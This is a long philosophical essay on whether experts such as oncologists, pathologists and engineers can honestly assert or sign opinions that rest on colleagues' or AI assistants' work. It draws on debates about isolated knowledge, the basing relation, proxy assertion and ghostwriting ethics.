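Benton argues that Matilda's assertion seems improper because it gives a misleading hint. Derek might want a verdict from any qualified oncologist, or he might want Matilda's own. If he wants hers, her flat statement suggests that she has studied his results, and she hasn't. To show that her grounds are not the problem, Benton puts Nancy in the consulting room. Matilda says the same words on the same basis, but Nancy can now answer Derek's questions, and the assertion no longer seems improper.

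Carter and Gordon reply that the fault is still in Matilda's grounds, because her hint is misleading only if they are poor. That seems right about the original case, but it doesn't explain why Nancy's arrival should remove the fault. Another possible rule is that an expert needs good reason to think that somebody present can explain the diagnosis. Benton considers this rule but finds it too strict, though it describes quite well what a patient is missing. An expert who signs a letter can also easily break it, because the reader can ask only the signer.

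Bird and Hills go further than Benton and see nothing wrong with Matilda's assertion. They describe Sarah, a haematologist whose laboratory analyses straightforward blood tests and sends her the result without the underlying data. She interprets only the doubtful cases. Bird and Hills note that automated systems increasingly do the routine analysis. When a routine result shows anaemia, Sarah tells the patient that he is anaemic. Working through the data herself would waste her time, because she would reach the same answer.

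Science also depends on such trust. Bird and Hills imagine a physicist, Fabiola, who wants to establish a claim *q*. One of her teams shows by experiment that *p* is true. Another proves that *p* implies *q*, dividing the proof among groups because it is too long for any one of them. Fabiola announces both findings and the conclusion *q*. If experts may not assert what they know only in this isolated way, she may not assert either premise behind her conclusion. The same rule would have barred England's chief medical officer from giving most of the figures in his Covid-19 briefings, because other people had done nearly all the analysis.

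They also describe the awkward conversation that would follow if Matilda were not allowed to tell Derek that he has cancer. She could still tell him that Nancy has concluded he has cancer, and that Nancy's diagnoses are reliable, which Matilda has learned from the hospital's statistics. So she could agree that Nancy knows he has it, and that whatever anyone knows is true. Yet when Derek asked whether he has cancer, she would have to say that she is not in a position to tell him.

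These examples refute the claim that an expert should never assert what she knows only from another expert. They are less effective against Lackey's narrower complaint, which applies only where the hearer has a right to expect more. Bird and Hills accept that Smith let the committee down, and that expectations explain why. They and Lackey still disagree about whether disappointing those expectations is a fault in the assertion or a breach of an understanding between the parties. The answer matters to the theory of assertion, but a signer who disappoints such expectations has let the reader down either way.

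Bird and Hills also point out that the committee trusts Smith because of his credentials, which show that he is reliable when he uses his own training but not that he is a good judge of whom to believe. So the committee may learn the cause of the disaster from him without being able to tell that it has learned it. The same problem arises with a doctor's signature, because a medical licence gives a patient little evidence of how well the doctor chooses software.

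### Testing what the doctor grasps

Most of the debate about assertion concerns how much support a speaker needs. Carter and Gordon argue that the kind of support can matter too, and that Matilda lacks an understanding of why Derek received this diagnosis. She would need to be able to complete the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because ..." informatively. Derek would still object if she lacked this understanding but was one of the world's leading authorities on cancer, whereas he would probably accept the news from someone whose only skill was reading tests for pancreatic cancer. Nor does she need to understand why he developed the disease, which might involve his weight or family history. Carter and Gordon do not require such understanding for every assertion, since someone who says that a bird is yellow need only have seen it.

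Anyone holding an AI draft can complete such a sentence, because the draft supplies the ending. A more demanding test comes from Alison Hills, the co-author of the reply to Lackey, who set out in 2009 what people can do when they understand why something is so. Her own examples were moral ones, but a medical one shows how the list works. Suppose an AI system examines slides of a tumour from a patient's thyroid gland and drafts a report that it is malignant because it has broken through its capsule, the layer of tissue around it. For one common type, called follicular, that is the right sort of reason. Broadly, pathologists class such a tumour as malignant if it has grown through its capsule or into blood vessels, and as benign if it has done neither. On Hills's account, a pathologist who understands why this tumour is malignant can

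1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is malignant,
2. explain it in her own words,
3. conclude that it is malignant when told that it has broken through its capsule,
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar tumour, such as one that has an intact capsule but has grown into a blood vessel,
5. give the right reason when told that this tumour is malignant,
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

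A pathologist with the draft in front of her could manage the third and fifth by reading it aloud, and a fluent paraphrase might be mistaken for the second. The changed cases are much harder to fake. A hospital could check whether its pathologists had understood their reports by taking the draft away and asking about a tumour with an intact capsule, just as the road authority could ask the bridge engineer about the new asphalt.

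Yet a well-trained pathologist could do all six without ever looking at the slides. Hills's abilities concern the connection between the breach and the malignancy, which the pathologist learned about in training. She may still be relying entirely on the system for the claim that this patient's tumour has broken through its capsule. Carter and Gordon would ask for some familiarity with the patient's own results, but they allow that hearing the exact details from someone else might be enough. A good draft provides those details. Someone who has read two paragraphs of findings also no longer has isolated knowledge, and so doesn't meet Lackey's definition.

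So a pathologist who reads a well-argued draft and follows all of it, but checks none of it, does better than Matilda by both of these standards. She can still fail to own the opinion. An earlier needle biopsy can damage a tumour's capsule in a way that resembles a breach, and if the system had mistaken that damage for a breach, she would have signed the report anyway. However well she could explain the opinion, she made no check that could have led her to reject it.

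Hills would not require doctors to pass her test before stating a diagnosis, because she and Bird think the division of labour in medicine and science makes this unnecessary. They suggest that the test may be more appropriate in ethics and aesthetics, where it can be important to reach one's own judgement. A pathologist may be entitled to state a diagnosis that she does not own in the five-condition sense, but the test is still useful for telling whether she owns the diagnosis she states.

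### When the source is better than the expert

This assumes that the expert's own judgement is worth having. If an AI system is right more often than she is, checking its verdict against her own view could make her opinions worse. The strongest form of this worry comes from Zagzebski's view that an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons, which then no longer count for or against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the account preemptive for that reason.

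A system's track record can make deferring to it attractive. Suppose a pathologist and a system each judge the same 100 tumours as benign or malignant (the figures are invented). The system judges 95 correctly and the pathologist 85, so she would do better by always deferring than by always following her own view. They agree on 84 tumours and are right on 82 of those. On the other 16, the system is right 13 times and the pathologist 3 times. Each time she overrules the system merely because she disagrees with it, she therefore has a 3 in 16 chance of being right. If giving her own view some weight leads her to overrule the system in a few randomly chosen disagreements, she will probably lower her score.

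Lackey objects that an account like this justifies too many beliefs. She imagines an otherwise reliable pastor who tells a member of his congregation that women are inherently inferior to men. The listener has plenty of reasons to think this is false, but if the pastor's word replaces those reasons, the listener is justified in believing him. Lackey and Dormandy think the listener should instead weigh the pastor's word alongside those reasons.

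A defender of Zagzebski might reply that the pastor is no authority on that subject, so his word doesn't preempt the listener's own reasons. That may well be true, but the listener has to work out where the pastor's authority stops, and the obvious way to do so is to use the reasons that preemption sets aside. The pathologist has the same difficulty. If the system reports on a thyroid tumour and she can see that the slide shows skin, she has excellent evidence that something has gone wrong. She would be foolish to disregard that evidence just because the system has a better record than she does.

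Suppose, in the same invented example, that she overrules the system on only four tumours, where she has noticed something specific, and is right about three of them. She now gets 97 right, which is better than either she or the system would do alone. Preemption is therefore good advice only for an expert who cannot tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes. Whether a given doctor can tell has to be measured, and confidence is a bad guide to it.

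If she cannot tell, though, it is rational for her to defer completely, but she then lacks most of what ownership requires and does not own the opinion. She believes the diagnosis and may be able to explain why a broken capsule matters, but her belief now rests on the system's track record. If she writes that the tumour is malignant *because* it has broken through its capsule, she gives a reason that is not her own. She would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily, and if another doctor challenges the finding, she can only point to the system.

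### Reporting deference as deference

The way out is for her to defer and to say that she has done so. Compare two reports by the same pathologist:

- "The tumour is malignant."
- "The system classes it as malignant, and I have not checked."

The flat version is true only if the tumour is malignant, but it also implies that the pathologist has good evidence for the diagnosis. Goldberg's *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech* (2010) argues that a person who asserts a claim represents herself as meeting some substantial standard of evidence for it. Most readers would take a pathologist's assertion to imply that she has examined the slides.

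In the other version, she makes two claims, one about the system's output and one about what she has done. She knows both first-hand, and both would still be true if the tumour turned out to be benign. On the central question, she relays the diagnosis without vouching for it. She owns everything she has said, and the misleading hint is gone.

Lackey considers a version of the case in which Matilda tells Derek that he has cancer, but adds that she has not seen his test results and has no specific reasons to offer. Lackey says Derek would still "rightly feel resentful, even incensed". Benton finds this implausible. He imagines Matilda explaining that she has not yet reviewed the results to her satisfaction, that the diagnosis is nevertheless not in doubt, and that they should meet again soon to go through it. Derek might be disappointed, but any resentment he still felt would be about compassion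 or professional conduct, not her grounds. In both versions, Matilda asserts that Derek has cancer and then discloses how she knows. The pathologist who relays the system's verdict has not asserted the diagnosis, so Lackey's complaint about flat assertion does not apply to her.

Honesty of this kind leaves more work for the reader. Goldberg argues that the further a statement falls short of assertion, the more work hearers must do to gain knowledge from it. He discusses speculation, but the point applies at least as strongly to a relayed opinion. A patient who reads that a system classes the tumour as malignant needs to know how often the system is right about such tumours, and very few patients know this. The patient may also reasonably ask what the pathologist contributed.

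She can answer that if she knows the system well. Bird and Hills consider judicious trust in other people's work an important part of expertise, and judging a diagnostic system takes similar skill. Sarah's laboratory works because somebody has established which tests are routine and which need a haematologist. A pathologist who has studied the system's record on follicular tumours, and knows which kinds of slide it misreads, could write: "The system classes the tumour as malignant. I have not examined the slides, but it is very reliable on tumours of this kind, and I advise treating this one as malignant." She would own that advice because she could explain it, would have withheld it for a kind of slide the system misreads, and could defend it with evidence she had assessed herself. If she knows nothing about the system's record, she should look at the slides or pass them to someone who will.

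## The lawyer who believes for one reason and argues from another

If a pathologist defers to an AI system but writes that a tumour is malignant because it has broken through its capsule, she gives a reason that did not convince her. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer in a similar position. His client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading makes him certain that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but valid argument for the client's innocence of that murder, which he understands and accepts. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe the police have caught the killer of all eight victims. Without his faith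 in the cards, he would give in to that wish and doubt his client again, despite the argument.

Lehrer thought the lawyer knows that his client is innocent, and knows it because of the argument, even though the argument does nothing to keep him convinced.

An expert who trusts an AI assistant and also follows the reasons in its draft is in much the same position as the lawyer. Stella, the creationist teacher, lacked the belief, and Matilda, the oncologist, lacked the reasons. The lawyer has both, and the only doubt is whether his belief is based on his reasons. One difference is that tarot cards are worthless as evidence, whereas an assistant may be very reliable. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, removes that difference by supposing that the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows it. The lawyer also has an advantage over the expert, because he found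 the argument himself, in evidence that the cards had no part in producing. An assistant may supply the verdict, the argument and the figures, so one mistake can affect all three.

### Having a reason and believing for it

A person has a good reason for a belief if she is aware of something that supports it well, but she believes it *for* that reason only if her belief is based on it. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter give the example of Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast of a 95 per cent chance of rain. Sam doesn't trust forecasts, but she woke up feeling sure that it would rain. She has an excellent reason for her belief but doesn't hold it for that reason. Philosophers say that the proposition that it will rain is "propositionally justified" for Sam, but that her belief is not "doxastically justified".

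Lehrer's critics think the lawyer resembles Sam. Robert Audi argued that the lawyer's belief can't be based on the argument, because the argument would have justified it and the belief isn't justified. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty. Given the actual cards, he would have believed his client innocent even if the client had committed the eighth murder. He would also have accepted other falsehoods from the cards, such as that the client's spouse did it.

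Korcz replies that these objections depend on the cards being unreliable, since with reliable cards the lawyer would not be right by luck. That is true, but reliable cards could justify his belief by themselves, and we would still not know whether the belief was based partly on the argument. Similarly, if an engineer trusts a very good assistant, her opinion about a bridge may be well justified without being based on the calculation in her letter.

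In court, the mismatch between a defence lawyer's reasons and his argument does little harm, because nobody takes the argument as an account of how he made up his mind. But if an expert writes to the road authority that the bridge is sound because the girder has strength to spare, the authority will assume that this is what convinced her.

### What makes a reason the basis

On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it in the right way. Blake-Turner gives the main argument for these accounts in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. You might have several good reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella suits your outfit, and it doubles as a walking stick. Something must distinguish the reason you act on from the others, and causation is the obvious candidate. By this standard, the lawyer's belief is based on the cards.

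The difficulty is explaining what "in the right way" means. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone unexpectedly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so. Similarly, an engineer might trust an assistant's verdict because the calculation in its draft is neatly laid out. The calculation has caused her opinion, but any neat page would have had the same effect. John Turri suggests that the reason must cause the belief through a habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the subject, objects that the habit may be a flaw the person disowns, such as a tendency to be swayed by neat pages.

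Marshall Swain tried to save Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual account. He held that a reason can be a belief's basis without causing it, provided that it *would* have caused the belief if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still had both the reason and the belief. Suppose the lawyer had still believed in his client's innocence without the cards. His wish to see one killer caught would have prevented that belief, so he must not have had the wish. Without it, the argument would have convinced him, so Swain counts the argument as a basis.

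Joseph Tolliver's objection concerns a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing out and back. She finds that it is one metre long, and the formula

period = 2π√(length / gravity)

gives about two seconds. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. But the formula also works backwards. If she had never measured the length and had somehow kept both beliefs, the period would have led her to the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that she believes the pendulum is a metre long because it takes two seconds to swing, which is the wrong way round. A defender could refuse to count the extra reasoning she would need. For a signed opinion there is a further problem. Swain holds the belief fixed and asks what would have supported it, whereas the road authority wants to know whether the engineer would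 have kept her opinion at all.

Lehrer came to hold a doxastic account, on which believing that a reason is a good one is enough to base a belief on it. The lawyer believes this about his argument, so his belief is based on it. Bondy and Carter defend this verdict with a simpler case. A lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists who have made it impossible for evidence to affect what she believes about her client's guilt. She reasons carefully from good evidence to the client's innocence, and would let the evidence affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter argue that she has drawn a normal inference, and that drawing an inference is enough to base a belief on its premises. They do not insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

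They compare him to a basketball player whose free throw is skilful even though the lights might have gone out. But a power cut would only have made the player miss, while a different card would have led the lawyer to the opposite conclusion with the same confidence.

The usual counterexample to doxastic accounts is closer still to the case of AI. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. But his belief that the shops are open surely does not now rest on his belief in God. An engineer who thinks a calculation supports her conclusion because the assistant told her so is in the same position. Korcz's own theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, handles this by requiring that her belief that the reason is a good one come from the reason and the conclusion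 themselves, not from someone's say-so. Because he also allows ordinary causes to establish a basis, critics find his theory an ad hoc mixture.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, gives a rough version of the dispositional account, on which your belief is based on a reason if you are disposed to revise the belief or give it up when you lose the reason. Evans (2012), in *The problem of the basing relation*, builds his dispositional account on the everyday observation that beliefs "stand or fall with their bases". Lehrer's lawyer would stay certain if his argument collapsed, so on this view the argument is not the basis of his belief.

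This faces an old problem about causes. Blake-Turner borrows an example in which a fragile vase falls to the floor and a demon who hates such collisions blasts it at the moment of impact. The vase shatters, as fragile things do, but not because it was fragile. Someone could likewise lose a reason and then drop the belief because of something else. The rough version also has trouble with a belief that has two good supports. If a table has four corner legs and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone, the table stays up when the middle leg is removed, even though that leg was part of the support.

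Kevin McCain's interventionist account can handle the table example. It treats a cause as something you could change in order to change the effect, leaving aside any back-up causes. A belief is based on a set of reasons if each reason is a direct and actual cause of the belief, and if the reasons together would sustain it without any of its other direct causes. Without the cards, the lawyer's argument would not sustain his belief, so McCain's account also counts against Lehrer.

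The standard problem with McCain's account is that it requires causes to be direct. The engineer reasons from the plans to the girder's strength, from the strength to the figure of 1.25, and from that figure to the safety of the bridge. The account implies that her final opinion is based on the figure but not on the plans. McCain replies that the opinion still *depends* on the plans, but this sounds like a change of vocabulary. Flowerree presses this objection in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, and also doubts that the account can be used to identify everything that spoils a belief's justification.

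All of these accounts have problems, but the last two address what matters for signed opinions. The road authority needs an opinion that would have been different if the calculation had come out differently. An engineer whose opinion doesn't depend on the calculation cannot provide that, even if she sincerely admires the calculation.

### Taking away one support at a time

The two accounts suggest a test. Suppose the engineer has a draft with the bridge calculation and the assistant's conclusion that the truck can cross, and she agrees with both.

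In the first case, a colleague notices that the draft took the girder's strength from the drawings of another bridge, so the calculation doesn't apply to this one. The engineer tells the assistant, which repeats that the truck can cross. The dispositional question is whether she gives up her opinion once the calculation no longer supports it.

In the reverse case, the calculation stands, but the company that runs the assistant withdraws every verdict it gave that week because of a fault that did not affect the calculations. This case raises McCain's question of whether the reasons can support the opinion on their own.

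"Dropping" the opinion here means no longer believing that the bridge is sound. She need not conclude that it is unsafe.

| Calculation fails, assistant still says yes | Calculation stands, verdict withdrawn | What her opinion is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Drops it | Keeps it | The reasons |
| Keeps it | Drops it | The assistant's say-so |
| Drops it | Drops it | Both, and she needs them together |
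| Keeps it | Keeps it | Both, with either enough alone, or neither |

Lehrer's lawyer belongs in the second row, with the cards in place of the assistant. An engineer in that row may still handle the draft responsibly in one respect, since she would probably strike out the calculation and ask the assistant for a new one if she heard about the wrong drawings. But she would be looking for a better argument for an opinion she had never doubted.

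An engineer in the third row will sign only if her own reasoning and the assistant agree. That can be a sensible policy for a dangerous bridge, but if her letter mentions only the calculation, it omits that she also relied on the assistant's agreement.

The last row is ambiguous, but taking away both supports at once resolves it. If she then drops the opinion, either support alone had been enough for her. If she keeps it, it rested on neither, and she may hold it because she has watched heavy trucks cross the bridge for twenty years or because she wants to keep the client.

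A careless version of the test would give the wrong result, because each support for the opinion is also evidence about the other. If the assistant used the wrong drawings, its other work may not be trustworthy either, so an engineer who relies only on its verdict might reasonably drop the opinion too. If a good system reverses its verdict on a bridge, an engineer with sound reasons of her own might reasonably recheck them. The second situation therefore needs a fault unrelated to the calculation. In the first, it helps if the engineer has separate evidence that the verdict is reliable, such as a long record of correct verdicts on similar bridges.

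She may also be wrong about what she would do. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon" who leaves people with true beliefs and good reasons for them, but secretly makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons, so that people are mistaken about why they believe things. An engineer can make a similar mistake without a demon if she overestimates how far the arithmetic persuaded her. Her sincere answers to the test are therefore weaker evidence than a record of what she did when a draft was wrong.

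### How a borrowed opinion becomes the expert's own

It would be unfair to hold an opinion's origin against it forever, because a belief can change its basis while its content stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes Pablo Neruda was a great poet because every great poet is a revolutionary and Neruda was one. Later he sees that this doesn't follow, since a revolutionary need not be a great poet. By then he also believes that every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. He still believes Neruda was a great poet, but for a different reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the theory that a belief's original cause fixes its basis, because people gain new bases and lose old ones.

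So an engineer can accept the assistant's verdict first and come to own the opinion later by reworking the argument, but the reworking has to involve more than the lawyer did. He went back to the evidence and followed an argument to the end, and his belief still rested on the cards.

The engineer should first take the girder's strength and the bridge's weight from the plans and the inspection file, and the truck's load from the haulage company's details. If she copies these figures from the assistant's draft, her result depends on the assistant for every number, however carefully she divides. She doesn't have to test the steel herself, and she can trust the inspectors' measurements as long as she has reason to think they are good.

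She also has to see for herself why the figures support the conclusion. Turri imagines two jurors who believe the same four pieces of evidence, which make it overwhelmingly likely that a man called Mansour is guilty. Both conclude from this evidence that he is guilty, but one works out that it supports that conclusion, while the other believes it does because she read it in tea leaves. The second juror has reasoned badly, even though she started from the right evidence. An engineer likewise needs to know why a result above 1 means "safe". If she accepts this only because she read it in the draft, she makes the same mistake as the second juror, though the draft is a better source than tea leaves.

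The engineer has to keep the answer open while she works. In Korcz's retelling, the lawyer searched the evidence for an argument he could present in court, and Audi accuses him of rationalizing a belief he already had. Korcz answers that the lawyer needn't be rationalizing if he doubts neither the argument nor his original reasons. Even so, a search that can end in only one answer is a poor way to find out whether that answer is right. The engineer has to be prepared to get 0.9, and to write a different letter if she does.

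Her opinion must also come to depend on the new reasons. If she finishes a perfect calculation but would still abandon her opinion without the assistant's verdict, she has added an argument to a borrowed belief. The opinion is her own once she would hold it based on the calculation and would drop it if the calculation failed, even if she also finds the assistant's agreement reassuring.

Much less than this can produce agreement. An engineer who reads the draft, nods at each line and finds nothing to object to may sincerely say that she agrees with the reasons, but so would an engineer in any row of the table. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a firm's engineers rework their drafts and half simply trust them. Those who rework accept 98 per cent of sound drafts and 10 per cent of unsound ones. Those who trust accept 99 per cent of both. If an engineer accepts a sound draft, the chance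 that she reworked it is

98 / (98 + 99) = 0.497

so her agreement has told the firm practically nothing. If she rejects an unsound draft, the chance is 90 / (90 + 1), or about 99 per cent. When most drafts are sound, a long record of agreement can build up without showing whether anyone has reworked anything.

Her own impression doesn't settle the matter either. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a belief can depend on an AI system's output even when the person feels that she reached it independently. The system may have shaped her view indirectly, by making some considerations look decisive and leaving others out. If a draft discusses only the girder, she may check the girder very well without asking about the bearings or the deck. Reading the draft first can therefore narrow her reworking before she starts it.

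The firm would learn more if she worked from the plans before opening the draft. She could not then borrow the draft's figure, and if her list of things to check included the bearings, she would notice that the draft had left them out.

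## The president and the speechwriter

An engineer who works from the plans before she opens a draft can compare the draft with her own view. But politicians often start from someone else's text. They read it, change some lines and deliver it, and the public treats the whole speech as theirs.

Theodore Sorensen was John F. Kennedy's speechwriter and one of his top advisers. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a study of speechwriters, repeats a second-hand story about a talk he gave. Someone in the audience asked whether he had written the line from Kennedy's inaugural address that begins "ask not what your country can do for you". Sorensen hesitated, then answered "Ask not", and the audience laughed. He didn't explicitly admit writing it, though the book presents his answer as a coy admission. Speechwriters are supposed to be discreet about what they wrote. David Frum supposedly lost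 his job with George W. Bush for claiming credit for the phrase "axis of evil".

Whichever of the two men found the words, it was Kennedy who asked Americans to serve their country.

### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) explains how this is possible by splitting the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The *animator* speaks the words. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content.

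In most conversation, one person does all three jobs of composing the words, voicing them and being committed to them. The jobs are split between people when somebody reads a deposition aloud, or when an interpreter translates a speech for a visiting president. The interpreter voices the speech, a speechwriter back home composed it, and the president is committed to it. A president can therefore be the principal of a speech, and in that sense own it, without composing any of it.

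Goffman adds that a principal speaks in a particular capacity, and that people can switch capacities during a meeting, which they call changing hats. An engineer who signs a bridge letter does so as an engineer, so the road authority expects it to draw on her training.

By this standard, all four bridge engineers are principals, including the one who skimmed. Goffman's roles explain how she can be committed to words she did not write, but they don't distinguish her from the engineer who redid the calculation. This is partly because his definition of a principal covers several things. He also describes the principal as someone "whose beliefs have been told", and a person can be committed to a statement that does not express her beliefs.

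He defines an author as someone who chooses the sentiments as well as the words. A speechwriter who receives a policy and finds good phrases for it does only part of that job, while an assistant that supplies the verdict on a bridge, the reasons and the wording does all of it.

### Speaking through a spokesperson

A president delivers a speechwriter's words himself, but a spokesperson speaks for him, and he need not be present. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig uses the term "proxy assertion" for cases where one person's authorized words count as another person's claim. His opening example is from March 2017, when Barack Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or his officials had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen, and the statement counted as Obama's own denial.

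For this to work, Ludwig says, the principal must have authorized the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who has been authorized. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if he had said them himself. If a spokesman for Richard Nixon says something that Nixon knows to be false, it is Nixon who has lied. The spokesman doesn't have to believe the statement or have evidence for it. He is sincere as long as he thinks he is saying what his principal wants said. But the principal is sincere only if he believes the statement.

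Spokespeople often have to improvise, and Ludwig compares those who do to ghostwriters. The principal they speak for is committed to the gist of what they say but not to every detail, since nobody can intend the details of an answer to a question they have not heard. For example, the Trump administration was not taken to share its press secretary Sean Spicer's view that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". A principal can adopt such details afterwards and stand behind them as if they had been intended, though Ludwig says this does not change what the principal intended at the time.

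Something similar happens when an expert signs a draft. The engineer who skimmed may have intended to tell the authority that the bridge is safe, without intending anything specific about the figure of 1.25 or the sentence on the girder. By signing, she adopts these details. Unlike an absent president, she can't easily disown them later, because the letter carries only her name.

In *Group Assertion* (2017), Lackey, who also devised the earlier teacher and oncologist cases, imagines that the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson to maintain that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it. Lackey concludes that the company has asserted this, although none of its members has any belief about it.

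She also distinguishes between bad and rogue spokespeople. A bad spokesperson misunderstands the company's position or hasn't listened in meetings, but her mistaken statement still counts as the company's. A rogue spokesperson speaks on a subject outside her authority or uses the press conference to expose the company, and her statement is then her own. The same sentence at the same press conference could therefore commit the company if a bad spokesperson said it, but not if a rogue one did.

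*Group Assertions and Group Lies* objects that Lackey's account cannot separate what a group asserts from what it merely implies. The paper holds that a group asserts only what it commits itself to by explicitly presenting it as true. A signed letter easily meets this stricter test, at least for the sentences in it.

A group can even be sincere about a view that none of its members holds. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet at the library on Fridays if the place is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members doubts each condition, so each condition wins a two-thirds majority. The club then announces that all three are met, although no member believes this. Ludwig counts the announcement as sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. This is fine for a chess club, but an engineering firm that voted this way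 on a bridge's girders, bearings and deck could certify a bridge that all its engineers thought was unsafe.

### A proxy or a tool

An AI assistant does not become an expert's spokesperson merely by answering clients' questions in her name, because a proxy has to do more than produce words on somebody's behalf. Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that proxies are autonomous agents, not instruments. They have to accept the role, and by doing so they expose themselves to blame and to claims for compensation if they act wrongly. The principal can also authorize only what the principal is entitled to do. I cannot have an estate agent sell a house that I don't own, and an engineer who is not competent to judge a kind of bridge cannot acquire a professional opinion on it by having something else form one for her.

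A proxy need not be a fully responsible adult. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks artificial speech can work in the same way, with a person or a company behind it, or in some cases nobody at all. Williams and Bayne object that proxy speech normally has an obvious principal, like the father, and that typical conversations with chatbots do not. This is less of a problem for an expert's assistant, because the expert is the obvious principal, and the difficulty there is with the assistant's role as proxy.

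Chatbots behave in some ways as if they had accepted a role. They defend what they have said, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. Williams and Bayne take this seriously, but they also review an argument that it is not enough, because a speaker must be open to sanctions. A thermometer could have a complaints button and clean and recalibrate itself once enough people had pressed it. It would respond to criticism, but nobody could sanction it, because losing its credibility would not be bad for it. According to the argument, present chatbots are in the same position, because there is little reason to think that they are conscious or care about anything. Williams and Bayne place them at the edge of assertion, in a category they call "proto-assertion". *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly doubts that AI systems can reflectively endorse anything.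 These matters are disputed, and someone who thinks that an AI system has interests will resist these claims.

A company can fire a spokesperson who makes unauthorized statements, and she is then responsible for them. But an assistant that adds an unauthorized sentence to a letter can't take responsibility for it. For this reason, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a responsibility gap. An assertion creates commitments to the particular person who hears it, and somebody has to honour them. Sparrow and Flenady warn against closing the gap by holding people responsible for claims they never asserted.

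Lackey describes a committee whose three members each upload some information to an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view. No member knows what the conclusion is. She says that nobody has asserted it, because nobody intended to convey it, and that people who read the report are learning from the system. She adds that the committee could even learn the conclusion from its own report. That isn't decisive evidence that nobody asserted it, since the directors of Philip Morris could also learn their company's view of an unfamiliar disease from the evening news. In that case, though, a spokesperson meant to tell the reporter something.

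If an assistant emails a client under an engineer's name to say that a bridge is safe, and the engineer has not seen the email, the case looks much more like the committee's report than like Obama's denial. Ludwig's account also requires the client to know about the arrangement, and here the client does not. If the engineer reads the message and sends it herself, she is the one making the assertion, so no proxy is needed. For now it is safest to treat the assistant as a tool and the signature as covering everything above it.

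### Bormann's charge

In 1961 the communication scholar Ernest Bormann called ghostwriting an unethical deception of the audience, similar to plagiarism. He thought listeners could not take a ghostwritten speech to represent the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement".

Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, put this charge to twenty speechwriters, most of them working for governments. Most rejected it, with replies that included "ridiculous" and "stupid". They usually argued that they represent a position the speaker already holds. A writer for a Swedish prime minister described learning over hours of conversation what he wanted to say and how. According to the writer, the prime minister had no time to write it all himself, would object if a draft got him wrong, and had never said anything he did not believe.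 A writer for a Cambridge vice-chancellor said that no one should deliver a speech they don't entirely endorse.

These speechwriters are defending their own trade, and the author recruited them at its conferences. Their reply is still a good one where the facts are as they describe, but that is not always the case. A writer for the Danish government saw an ethical problem where speaker and writer collaborate too little, and one in Canada said that the approval process often edits out the speaker's authenticity. Sorensen was also something of an exception. According to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites, presidents since Lyndon Johnson have mostly given their speeches to specialists who have weak ties to the president and to policymaking.

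Business speechwriters can start with even less guidance from the speaker. For *Ghosting Authenticity*, Bruss (2011) interviewed Alan Perlman, a linguist who joined General Motors as a speechwriter. A few weeks into the job, Perlman had to write a speech for the chief executive, Roger Smith, and asked a vice president what Smith should say. The vice president replied, "Alan, why don't you give him a first draft?" Perlman realized that he would have to be Smith's "alter-intellect". He recalled that some executives had the ideas they needed, but others were poor at coming up with them and he "had to fill in the pieces".

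In cases like these, the speaker forms a position only after the draft is written. The speaker may adopt it sincerely, but the speechwriters' defence no longer applies, because the speaker had no earlier view for the writer to represent.

Even where it does apply, the reply only half answers Bormann. His complaint was about ability, and theirs is a point about position. Kennedy's listeners may have overestimated his gift for a phrase, but that did them little harm if they were right about where he stood. Many of them presumably knew that presidents have help. (Perhaps not all that vividly. One scholar of the subject remarks that most speeches would suffer badly if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter.)

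Bormann's charge applies much more strongly to an expert, because her readers come to her for the ability itself and take the letter as evidence that she has exercised it. One American business speechwriter in the survey defended the trade by saying that you would hire a surgeon rather than take out your own gall bladder. That defense works for an executive who can't write, but it works badly for an expert, who is in the position of the surgeon, whose patients would object if they learned that someone else had operated.

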